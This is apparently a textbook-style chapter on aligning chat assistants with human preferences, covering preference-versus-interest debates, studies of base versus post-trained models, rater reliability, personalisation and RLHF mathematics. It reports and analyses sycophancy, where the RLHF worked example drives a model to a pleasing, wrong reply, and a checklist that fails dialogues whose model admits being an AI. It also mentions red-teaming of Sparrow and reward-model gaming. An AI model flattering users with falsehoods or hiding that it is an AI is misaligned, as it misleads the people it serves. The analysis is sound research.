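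This works only if the lapses are random, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite extensive psychological research showing that people depart from rational choice systematically. Anger is an obvious case. If the furious user picks the scorching draft 70% of the time, a researcher using the formula will conclude that they value it more, and collecting further choices in the same mood will only make the researcher more confident of this.

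A deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and the result depends on the situation, on other people and on time. If the user cares about both honesty with the sister and peace in the family, but has no fixed way to weigh one against the other, there may be no settled preference to discover.

They propose aligning an assistant with the standards that suit its role. A good assistant, on their account, admits that it doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and it recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and it might refuse a request to harm others directly. For the message to the sister, the assistant would probably write an angry draft but question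 the line that tells her not to call.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preference-based training already works somewhat like this. When a company asks paid judges which reply is more helpful, harmless or truthful, the judges apply a standard. They don't report what they would want for themselves. A developer should keep this in mind when reading any preference judgement, since a paid judge with a page of guidelines and the user in the middle of the quarrel could easily choose different drafts. (Users also disagree with one another, which is a separate difficulty.)

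Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate and agree on them. At present, companies mostly write their own, as OpenAI did with its policy on responding to users who ask whether to leave a boyfriend.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, look for standards in the nature of conversation. They analyse how people and conversational agents communicate, use that analysis to formulate ideal norms, and explore how those norms apply in different domains of discourse. In the sister's case, wild exaggeration would suit a comic sketch but not a summary of the dispute for a family mediator.

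Conversation can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, so a system can satisfy those preferences by respecting them or by shaping them, and a measure of satisfaction will not distinguish the two. An assistant that agreed with every complaint about the sister might make the user angrier and more eager for harsh drafts, then receive high ratings for writing them.

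Preferences are still worth collecting. For tone, length and most everyday requests, the user's judgement is probably the best guide. Appealing to the user's interests makes most sense when the stakes are high and the user would probably judge differently the next day. Developers have to decide which conversations those are, and will sometimes follow preferences when they should have put interests first, and sometimes do the reverse.

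### Assistants predict people worse than base models do

Human behaviour may seem a more neutral target than preferences, since it requires no theory of what is good for anyone. The choice between them matters because post-training tends to make models worse at predicting people, which suggests that people do not generally behave in the ways they approve of.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset called Psych-201 from hundreds of psychology experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses, and each transcript records one person's whole session. In one example, a participant judges whether compound words exist in English. The participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but also rejects "seaplane", which is a real word. The model's task is to predict the participant's answers, so it does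 badly on "seaplane" if it puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer.

The researchers measured fit by the probability that a model gave to each response before seeing it. The measure is the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid h_i)$$

where $y_i$ is what the person did and $h_i$ is everything in the transcript up to that point. Lower values mean better predictions. They compared each base model with its post-trained versions and expressed the gap as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

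In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better. The average gap was $d = 0.11$ for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. The gap also grew over time. In Qwen, a family of openly available Chinese models, the gap for instruction-following models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also improved over these generations. Even the largest of these gaps is modest, since the usual rule of thumb treats a $d$ of 0.2 as small. The result is convincing mainly because it recurs across three model families, many sizes and every type of experiment.

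Overconfidence alone does not explain the result. Post-trained models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer answers, but if this only made them overconfident, their most likely answer would still match people's choices as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that this match also got worse in experiments with a fixed set of options. Giving the model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, changed the fit little, by no more than 0.02 in either direction.

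The researchers' explanation is that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from human writing, and post-training then replaces these with correct answers. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it by varying the training.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar gap in games, and also found where it stops. They took 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained one from the same developer, and had them predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. For each decision, a model received the rules and the history of the game. The researchers then read off the probability it gave to each permitted answer and rescaled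 these to add up to one. In bargaining, for example,

$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{accept}) + P(\text{reject})}$$

The team measured fit as the correlation between this probability and people's actual decisions, coded as 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. After the team excluded pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22.

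The margins of these wins were not trivial. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. However, many of the pairs come from the same few model families, so the comparisons are less independent than their number suggests.

The pattern reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 on games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Even within the bargaining games, they won 61 to 32 in the first round and lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

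Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training favours behaviour people approve of over the way they actually behave. Judges approve of fair and cooperative answers, so training makes those answers more likely. Predicting that people will act this way works reasonably well when two strangers meet once. It works less well after several rounds, when people have been cheated or insulted and some bluff or retaliate in ways a judge would not recommend. A general loss of ability can't explain this pattern, because post-trained models would then have done worse on the simple games as well. The same problem probably affects predictions about a quarrel between sisters, who have a long history with each other.

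The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the one-off games, post-trained models' predictions correlated more closely with the Nash equilibrium than base models' predictions did (0.41 against 0.28 on average). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. The result suggests a shift towards textbook answers, which people don't always admire. In a single prisoner's dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. Neither team asked people which choices they endorsed. Everyone in the multi-round games was also playing against a language model, though none knew this for certain.

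The two studies also seem to disagree about risky choices, where Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse. This may be partly because the studies used different measures. Suppose that 60% of people take the gamble in half of a set of problems, and 40% do in the other half. A model that predicts 95% for the first half and 5% for the second has a perfect correlation with these rates, yet its negative log-likelihood is about 1.23, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time. History may matter too. The transcripts in Psych-201 contain a person's earlier responses, and Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted better in games with a history.

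Ordinary dialogue shows the same gap. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, had seven pairs of base and post-trained models continue conversations in place of a human speaker. The conversations came from Reddit, people's chats with AI, and tasks two people did together. Base models predicted the real human messages about as well as their own output. Post-trained models predicted their own output very well and the human messages much less well, which suggests that their writing varies less than people's.

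This matters for developers who test a system on simulated users. It may partly explain why the simulated patients in the medical trial gave such uniform results. Kang and colleagues suggest having a base model write several possible messages and a post-trained model pick one without rewriting it. This pairing gave the best overall accuracy and variety in their tests.

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model that had received extra training on human responses from some of the experiments in Psych-201. On tasks outside its training, its predictions improved by an average $d$ of 0.28 (with a standard error of 0.10), more than the average loss in any Qwen generation. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than whether a model receives further training. However, Centaur's training aimed only at prediction,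 so the result doesn't show whether one model can both predict people well and be an assistant they like.

Human behaviour is a poor target for a conversational AI's replies, because a model that reproduced it would sometimes lose patience with the user or hold a grudge. It is a much better target for a model that simulates users in testing.

### Whether people want a partner that seems human

People who don't want an assistant to hold a grudge may still want it to sound like a person. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*. Their framework, AnthroDial, imitates private messaging in Chinese. One card describes the character the model plays, including age, job, habits of speech and subjects the character knows little about. Another describes the relationship and the situation. At each step the model either writes a message and sets a delay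 before sending it, stays silent, or ends the chat. If the other person writes during the delay, the model can revise its unsent message.

The team first trained models on 16,436 such decisions, taken from dialogues that an AI judge had passed, some only after repair. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with extra weight on the qualities where the model was weakest. They tested each model on 100 cases, using a checklist with items such as natural wording, memory of earlier facts and comforting someone before trying to solve their problem. A dialogue passed only if it satisfied every item.

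The best trained model, with 27 billion parameters, passed 39% of its valid dialogues, up from 16% before training. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the models without this training, passed 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 10%. On the average score, which gives credit for partial success, the trained model's lead over Gemini was much smaller, at 98.5 to 97.3 out of 100.

These scores are weak evidence of what people like, because an AI judge did all the scoring. Reinforcement learning also rewarded high scores from that judge on the same pairings of characters and situations that appear in the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to score well with this judge in these cases. Song and colleagues warn against reading the scores as definitive human preferences.

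The checklist also conflicts with users' interests because the whole dialogue scores zero if the model mentions that it is an AI. Someone describing their anger at a sister has good reason to want to know whether a person or an AI is reading it. Song and colleagues write that a deployed system should tell people they are talking to an AI, especially when they are emotionally vulnerable, but a system that did so during the conversation would fail the test.

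Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked at what people actually choose. Their measure of human-like tone, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said". For a text $s$,

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{he said } s) + P(\text{she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}$$

A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero, and a line of computer code scores below zero. The measure covers only the first 300 characters, so openings such as "Happy to help!" strongly affect the score. Four annotators judged whether sample texts seemed human. They largely agreed with one another, and their labels matched the scores better than chance.

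Human-like tone is different from behavioural alignment. On a measure of human-like tone, chatbots' replies scored higher than ordinary web text, a difference Cheng and colleagues attribute to post-training. A model can therefore come to sound more human during post-training while getting worse at predicting what people will do.

The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preference judgements. On average, the replies people preferred were slightly less human-like than the ones they rejected. The difference was largest, though still only about 4%, in PRISM, a collection of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries, many of them about contested moral and political questions. Age, gender, race and familiarity with chatbots made no significant difference in that collection. For greetings, the preferred replies were instead about 3% more human-like,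 but this difference was not statistically significant.

It is unclear how much of this is about tone. One person asked how to make a piece of code asynchronous. The preferred reply listed several ways to do it, while the rejected one, "No problem, I can help you with that!", sounded more human but did not answer the question. Across a large collection of such comparisons, a preference for useful content could easily look like a dislike of friendliness.

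A more direct test gave a weaker result. The team trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human, using 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like reply. Participants then compared its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts, with three people judging each. They preferred the less human-like version on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that most people dislike a human-like tone, but it also doesn't support the assumption that they want more of it.

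The participants' comments are perhaps more useful than the totals. Those who chose the less human-like replies often found them clearer and less wordy, and some objected to software that pretends to have feelings. One disliked a chatbot implying that it was sorry, as the warm reply about Sam does at the start. Others preferred the original because it was friendly and engaging.

Cheng and colleagues used English data about general-purpose assistants, and they cite other research in which people preferred more empathetic language for emotional support. Their averages are therefore a poor guide to what someone wants from a companion app, or from an assistant during a family quarrel. A developer would need to ask people who use the system for that purpose, ideally by having them compare replies that differ only in tone.

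## Collecting people's judgements

A developer who wants people's opinions of the drafts to the sister has to decide how to word the question and whom to ask, and both decisions affect the result. The draft people choose when asked "Which draft is better?" may do worse than another when they are asked "Does this draft insult anyone?" The furious user may also prefer a different draft from the one chosen by a paid rater who is reading about the quarrel for the first time.

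### What each kind of question records

The simplest question to ask a person is which of two replies is better. They don't need to decide what a seven out of ten means. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes training on such rankings as common practice, with ratings as an extra. But a choice alone doesn't record how strongly the person felt, or why, so someone who slightly prefers one reply gives the same answer as someone who is appalled by the other.

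A scale that runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better" partly captures how strongly raters prefer one reply. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) tests asking raters how much they would pay to get the better reply. Raters said this took roughly 6–10% longer, and training on the amounts gave a mean squared error 56% lower than training on plain choices. The amounts are hard to combine across raters, though, because people may differ in how freely they spend as well as in how much they care.

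A rating scores one reply by itself, for example from 1 to 5. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They point out that a researcher can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They also acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought than making a choice, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

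*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that thumbs-up ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, but that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. One user may press the button because the answer was correct, another because it was funny. The button also can't distinguish a good reply from a slightly better one. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) therefore recommends collecting both ratings and comparisons. People can easily rate climate denial as harmful, but when two explanations of climate change are both sound, a comparison is more informative.

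Written critiques can give reasons, and can ask for something that none of the replies offered. After each conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked what an ideal one would have looked like and what was missing, and people wrote 29 words on average. The difficulty is that somebody then has to interpret the answers. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted 1,500 written answers by the values they expressed, and a second person independently sorted a tenth of them. Researchers usually correct such agreement for chance:

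$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if people answered at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two readers scored 0.49.

### Sparrow: asking about one rule at a time

A developer can also ask people whether a reply broke a particular rule. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used both these judgements and overall preferences to build Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot, at DeepMind. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Another rule forbade the chatbot to claim feelings or opinions, so a reply that began "I'd be furious" would have broken it.

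Raters did two kinds of task. To record preferences, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several next messages, and the conversation continued from there. To test the rules, each rater received one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and judged whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgements, used both to improve the chatbot, and collected new judgements of the improved version.

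Sparrow could also search the web. When it did, raters saw the passage it used and judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it. They judged 78% of the answers that came with evidence to be both plausible and supported. Such an answer can still be incorrect, since the passage itself may be wrong. In a small separate check, the researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers to be true or mostly true.

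When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. But Sparrow was little better than earlier versions at following the rules on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice, partly because the team had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being.

To see whether specific rules were worth the effort, the team collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. In about half, participants tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two raters judged each conversation against every rule. Their agreement on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule was 0.53, compared with 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful. Specific rules also led participants to test for problems they otherwise neglected. Those looking for harm in general seldom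 tried to get financial advice, even though it was on their list of examples.

But a list of rules covers only the harms its writers thought of. At least 19 of the general attacks revealed harms that no rule mentioned. A rater who sees one conversation also can't detect a pattern across many. Under Sparrow's rule against stereotypes, a rater could flag the statement that women don't make good scientists, but not a tendency to leave women out when users ask about notable scientists. On a test with ambiguous questions about social groups, training raised the average bias towards stereotyped answers from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias.

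Developers need people's judgements about both preferences and rule-breaking. A chatbot that answers every message with "I can't answer that" breaks no rules but is useless. However, when Glaese and colleagues trained a version of their chatbot on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more but could make it break the rules more often. Many of the people choosing between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

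### Whom to ask

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM partly to find out how much the choice of judges matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 participants, including groups matched to the UK and US censuses, and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They asked each person for two conversations on any topic, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that length would not determine the ratings.

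The models' ranking depended on who was rating and what they talked about. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than overall. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and badly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because even random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

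The team then simulated a small panel choosing its favourite model for everybody. Smaller panels more often chose a model that the wider population rated lower, and all-male panels tended to choose worse for everyone else. Panels of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the US population as a whole than representative panels did, but they left non-white participants worse off, which an average rating would have hidden.

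No model was the top choice of a majority. The most popular one in the US sample was ranked first 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. Picking at random would give 25%, so people agreed to some extent.

PRISM is broader than most collections of judgements, but everyone in it was an English-speaking online worker, and the group leaned white, Western and educated. Recruiting more widely would help but may not be enough. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) describes research that found post-training steered models towards Western tastes and values. One of the researchers recalls an example in which a Muslim user asked a chatbot to complete a sentence about going out with friends to drink, and it added "whiskey". The researcher also notes that these models' raters are often from Southeast Asia, while the English text comes from English-speaking countries.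 The bias may therefore come from the text or the instructions as well as from the raters.

People also use the same word for different wishes. The answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted came from PRISM, whose participants had written instructions for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But some of these people wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, some wanted the consensus of experts with sources, and some wanted unpopular facts that they thought political correctness was hiding. On a contested subject, a reply that cites the expert consensus would satisfy some of them and annoy others. (The answers were quick and unprompted, so the other 51% presumably weren't asking for falsehoods.)

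People disagree more openly about human-likeness. About 15% of participants mentioned it, and of those 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% had mixed feelings. One asked to feel as if they were talking to a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy". Others attached conditions that a choice between two replies can't capture, for instance that the AI should never sound human unless the user asks it to.

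*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) makes the strongest claim about disagreement. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. For each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, the researchers ranked the models from that user's votes alone and compared the result with the ranking from everyone's votes. With Elo scores, which are updated after every vote, the average rank correlation was 0.43. With the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates every model's strength from all the votes at once, the average was 0.04, which is almost no correlation.

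These figures probably exaggerate how much tastes differ. Users asked an average of 59 questions each, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. With so few votes, even someone with perfectly average tastes would produce a fairly scrambled ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry method picks up individual tastes that Elo smooths away, but a method more sensitive to individual votes also picks up more chance variation. They found that a user's topics and writing style predicted their scores better than the average ranking did, which suggests that some of the differences are real. However, this test covered only 18 users, and the team had tuned its prediction models on the same 18.

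### When 60% want warmth and 40% don't

Disagreement matters because a single score can't satisfy both sides. Suppose 60% of users prefer the warm reply about Sam and 40% prefer a terse one. The developer collects side-by-side choices and fits one score for each style, $s_w$ for warm and $s_t$ for terse, with the usual formula

$$P(\text{warm preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_w-s_t)}}$$

For this to equal 0.6, the warm style must score about 0.41 higher. A model trained to get high scores will then give everyone warm replies, and 40% of users will get the style they like less. Asking more people won't help, because it only makes the 0.41 estimate more precise. Giving warm replies at random 60% of the time is worse, since it suits only 52% of users ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

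Choices alone also don't show whether the minority cares more. If the 60% rated the warm reply one point higher and the 40% rated the terse reply three points higher, giving everyone terse replies would produce the higher average rating.

To do better than 60%, the developer has to know something about each user. The table compares some ways of finding out, under invented assumptions. Users come from two groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 40% of the other prefer warmth. In any single comparison, a user has an 80% chance of picking the style they generally prefer. If there is a style setting, a quarter of the users who prefer terse replies change it.

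| Method | Users who get the style they prefer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 60% | Nothing about the user |
| A score for each group | 70% | Knowing which group a user belongs to |
| A score for each user | 90% | Three comparisons from every user |
| A style setting, warm by default | 70% | Users who find the setting and change it |
| Asking each time | Close to 100% | An extra question, and users who know what they want |

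Group scores are useful only if people are grouped well, and the obvious categories may be the wrong ones. In the study of human-like tone, which also drew on PRISM, age, gender and race made no significant difference to how human-like people wanted replies to sound.

A score for each user sounds as if it needs a separate model for every person, but it can be simple. One kind of personalised preference model describes a reply $y$ by features $x_k$, such as its length or whether it has a table, and gives it the score

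$$s_i(y) = \sum_k (w_k + d_{ik})\,x_k(y)$$

where $w_k$ is how much people like feature $k$ on average and $d_{ik}$ is how far user $i$ departs from that average. A new user starts with every $d_{ik}$ at zero, and so gets what the average person would like. Each choice the user makes then moves the numbers a little.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 115,000 Arena votes to estimate a fuller model of this kind, with added terms for accuracy and for which language model wrote the reply. They then simulated 1,000 users choosing between replies from different services. The baseline service always gave the reply of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten language models on average. A service that picked from the ten models' replies to suit the average user beat the baseline 54% of the time. One that also took the individual user's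 known tastes into account won 65% of the time, or 60% if it had to estimate those tastes from 40 comparisons. Gemini itself beat the baseline 68% of the time when given up to four plain sentences describing what the user liked.

The last result is encouraging for style settings, which work in much the same way. But links account for 42% of the gain from such instructions, and the formula gives credit for a link whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, that result would be 61%. All of these figures are predictions from the fitted formula, not new votes by people. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate lasting differences between people from day-to-day changes in one person's taste.

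Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, try to separate a user's lasting preferences from passing ones. Their assistant writes short notes for itself, such as a reminder to show each step when solving algebra. It also keeps two profiles of the user, one that carries over between sessions and one that resets each session, and uses both to choose which notes to consult before replying. It updates the profiles from the user's next message, which is an implicit signal rather than an explicit judgement. In tests with simulated users on mathematics and coding, the assistant completed about as many tasks as a strong competitor but required less effort from the users.

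Asking people is better when the answer depends on the situation or when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Few people seem to object to tailoring in principle. About 12% of PRISM participants asked for some form of it in their written instructions, and 1% said they didn't want it.

### Tailoring and the user's mistakes

An assistant that learns each user's preferences may also learn which errors they like. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a PRISM participant who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. A score fitted to that person's ratings would favour less accurate replies. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena users gave no weight to accuracy, at least as an AI judge measured it.

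One answer is to tailor only the style. In the test with plain-language instructions, nearly all of the predicted gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and changes in accuracy contributed little. This shows that a developer can adapt style without giving up much accuracy. But the instructions covered only style, and an assistant that learns from everything a user rewards might also change more than its style.

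Another answer is to let users shape the assistant as they please, as long as it keeps to certain shared rules. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, following earlier work, call this "personalisation within bounds". A developer might build it by collecting judgements about preferences and rules separately, as Sparrow's developers did. Someone still has to set the bounds, and people disagree about those too. Of the PRISM participants who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them.

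A single standard for everyone also has this problem. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations, they found two in which the participant had chosen the reply with the most errors. If a developer pools the judgements, choices like these affect the replies everyone gets. Tailoring replies to each user limits the effect to the person who made the choice, but it also removes the influence of other people who would have noticed the error. It seems sensible to let users decide about length, warmth and formatting, but to hold facts to a common standard. Confidence is harder to classify because it looks like a matter of style but affects what people believe.

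### What raters get wrong

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a reply affects how people judge it. They told language models to write either cautiously or assertively, then asked one group of crowd workers to mark errors and another to rate overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the writing was assertive. They thought the cautious replies contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though good replies may simply sound more assertive.

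The researchers' own marking isn't a perfect standard, because they knew what they were looking for. But carelessness is unlikely to explain the crowd's mistakes. To check that raters were paying attention, the team had included replies that belonged to a different question, and raters scored these lower than the reply beside them over 97% of the time. The raters also marked the misplaced replies as less factual, although their facts were no worse. People seem to form an overall impression and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

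The same study found that factual errors affected overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did. In newer votes, small errors also had little effect. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a reply with a perfect accuracy score beats an otherwise identical one that scores 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time, while a reply that is one standard deviation longer but equally accurate wins 60% of the time. Serious errors matter more, since they estimate that a score of 7 beats a score of 3 in 73% of cases.

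A preference for longer replies can be reasonable, because a longer reply may contain more useful information. But users of the Chinese assistant in the *UXBench* study often complained that replies were too long. Their judgements may differ from those of Arena voters because they were trying to get something done, whereas Arena voters compare two replies and move on. About 9% of Arena users also prefer shorter replies when they vote.

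Raters also often disagree, especially about the qualities that matter in social conversation. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared replies to people with dementia, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.12. More specific questions can help, as they did with Sparrow. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), agreement among seven raters ranged from 40% to 100% on which reply was better, and from 58% to 100% on named attributes. That study used only 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them.

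The right response to low agreement among raters depends on its cause. If raters are careless or unsure, adding more of them will help. When each picks the better reply 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If they share a bias, such as trust in a confident tone, a bigger panel will repeat it. If they have different tastes, taking the majority hides differences the developer needs to know about. Showing the same people the same pairs a few weeks later would help to separate carelessness from taste. People who reverse their own choices are probably unsure, while those who repeat them and still disagree with everyone else probably want something different. However, raters' standards can also drift between the two sessions.

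## Training a model on preference judgements

Users will send messages that no rater has seen, so the model has to learn from the raters' judgements what makes one reply better than another. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages.

### Imitation, a reward model and reinforcement learning

In the first stage, people write good replies to a range of messages, and the developer trains the base model to predict these replies, much as it earlier learned to predict other text. But good replies take time to write, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgements of replies are often easier to collect than expert examples.

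The second stage therefore uses comparisons. The model writes two or more replies to the same message, people choose between them, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. The formula used earlier for the warm and terse replies, known as the Bradley–Terry formula, turns these numbers into predictions about people:

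$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

To fit the reward model, the developer minimises a loss that is large when the model gives a low probability to the choice a person made:

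$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}))}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. When raters split 75 to 25 over a pair, the average loss is lowest at a score gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, because the formula then gives a probability of 75%.

In the third stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring the new replies that the model writes. People don't have to read these replies, so the developer can use far more of them. The aim is a high average score, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is usually the model from the first stage:

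$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a message, $y$ is a reply, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that reply. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the model behaves exactly like the reference model, and it grows as the two become less alike. $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

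The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on the reference model's replies, and its scores become less reliable for other kinds of reply. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since a model trained without it could settle on a single high-scoring answer.

### How a majority taste becomes near-uniform behaviour

This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each reply the probability

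$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective using $\pi^*$. For each message it becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Training can't change the first part, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

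Suppose a user asks the assistant to confirm that Sam's silence proves Sam is jealous. With probability 0.6, the reference model gives a blunt, correct reply: "No. You can't tell that from silence." With probability 0.4, it gives a pleasing, wrong one: "Yes, it does. Some people can't bear to see a friend do well." If 75% of raters prefer the pleasing reply, the reward gap is about 1.1. The table shows how the best possible model would reply at three settings of the penalty.

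| Setting | Blunt, correct reply | Pleasing, wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 40% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 33% | 67% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 14% | 86% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 2% | 98% |

For $\beta = 0.5$, the reward multiplies the pleasing reply's 0.4 by $\exp(1.1/0.5)$, or about 9, to give 3.6. The blunt reply stays at 0.6, so the pleasing reply's probability becomes 3.6 out of 4.2, or 86%.

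A quarter of the raters preferred the correct reply, yet at $\beta = 0.25$ only about one user in fifty would get it. The change comes from maximising the score, since the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. Maximising turns a preference held by most people into something the model does nearly every time. A smaller majority has the same effect at a smaller $\beta$. If 60% of users prefer the warm reply about Sam and the reference model gives warm and terse replies equally often, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model is warm 98% of the time.

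This effect also makes the method useful. If 75% of raters had preferred the correct reply, the same training at $\beta = 0.25$ would have raised its probability from 60% to over 99%. Real training runs for a limited time and may stop short of the optimum, but it shifts probabilities in this direction.

### InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI used all three stages to turn GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, into an assistant named InstructGPT. It also trained versions with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work.

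About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, wrote and ranked replies. The imitation stage used about 13,000 prompts (the messages a model responds to), most of which the contractors wrote. The reward model used 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 from customers, without human judgements.

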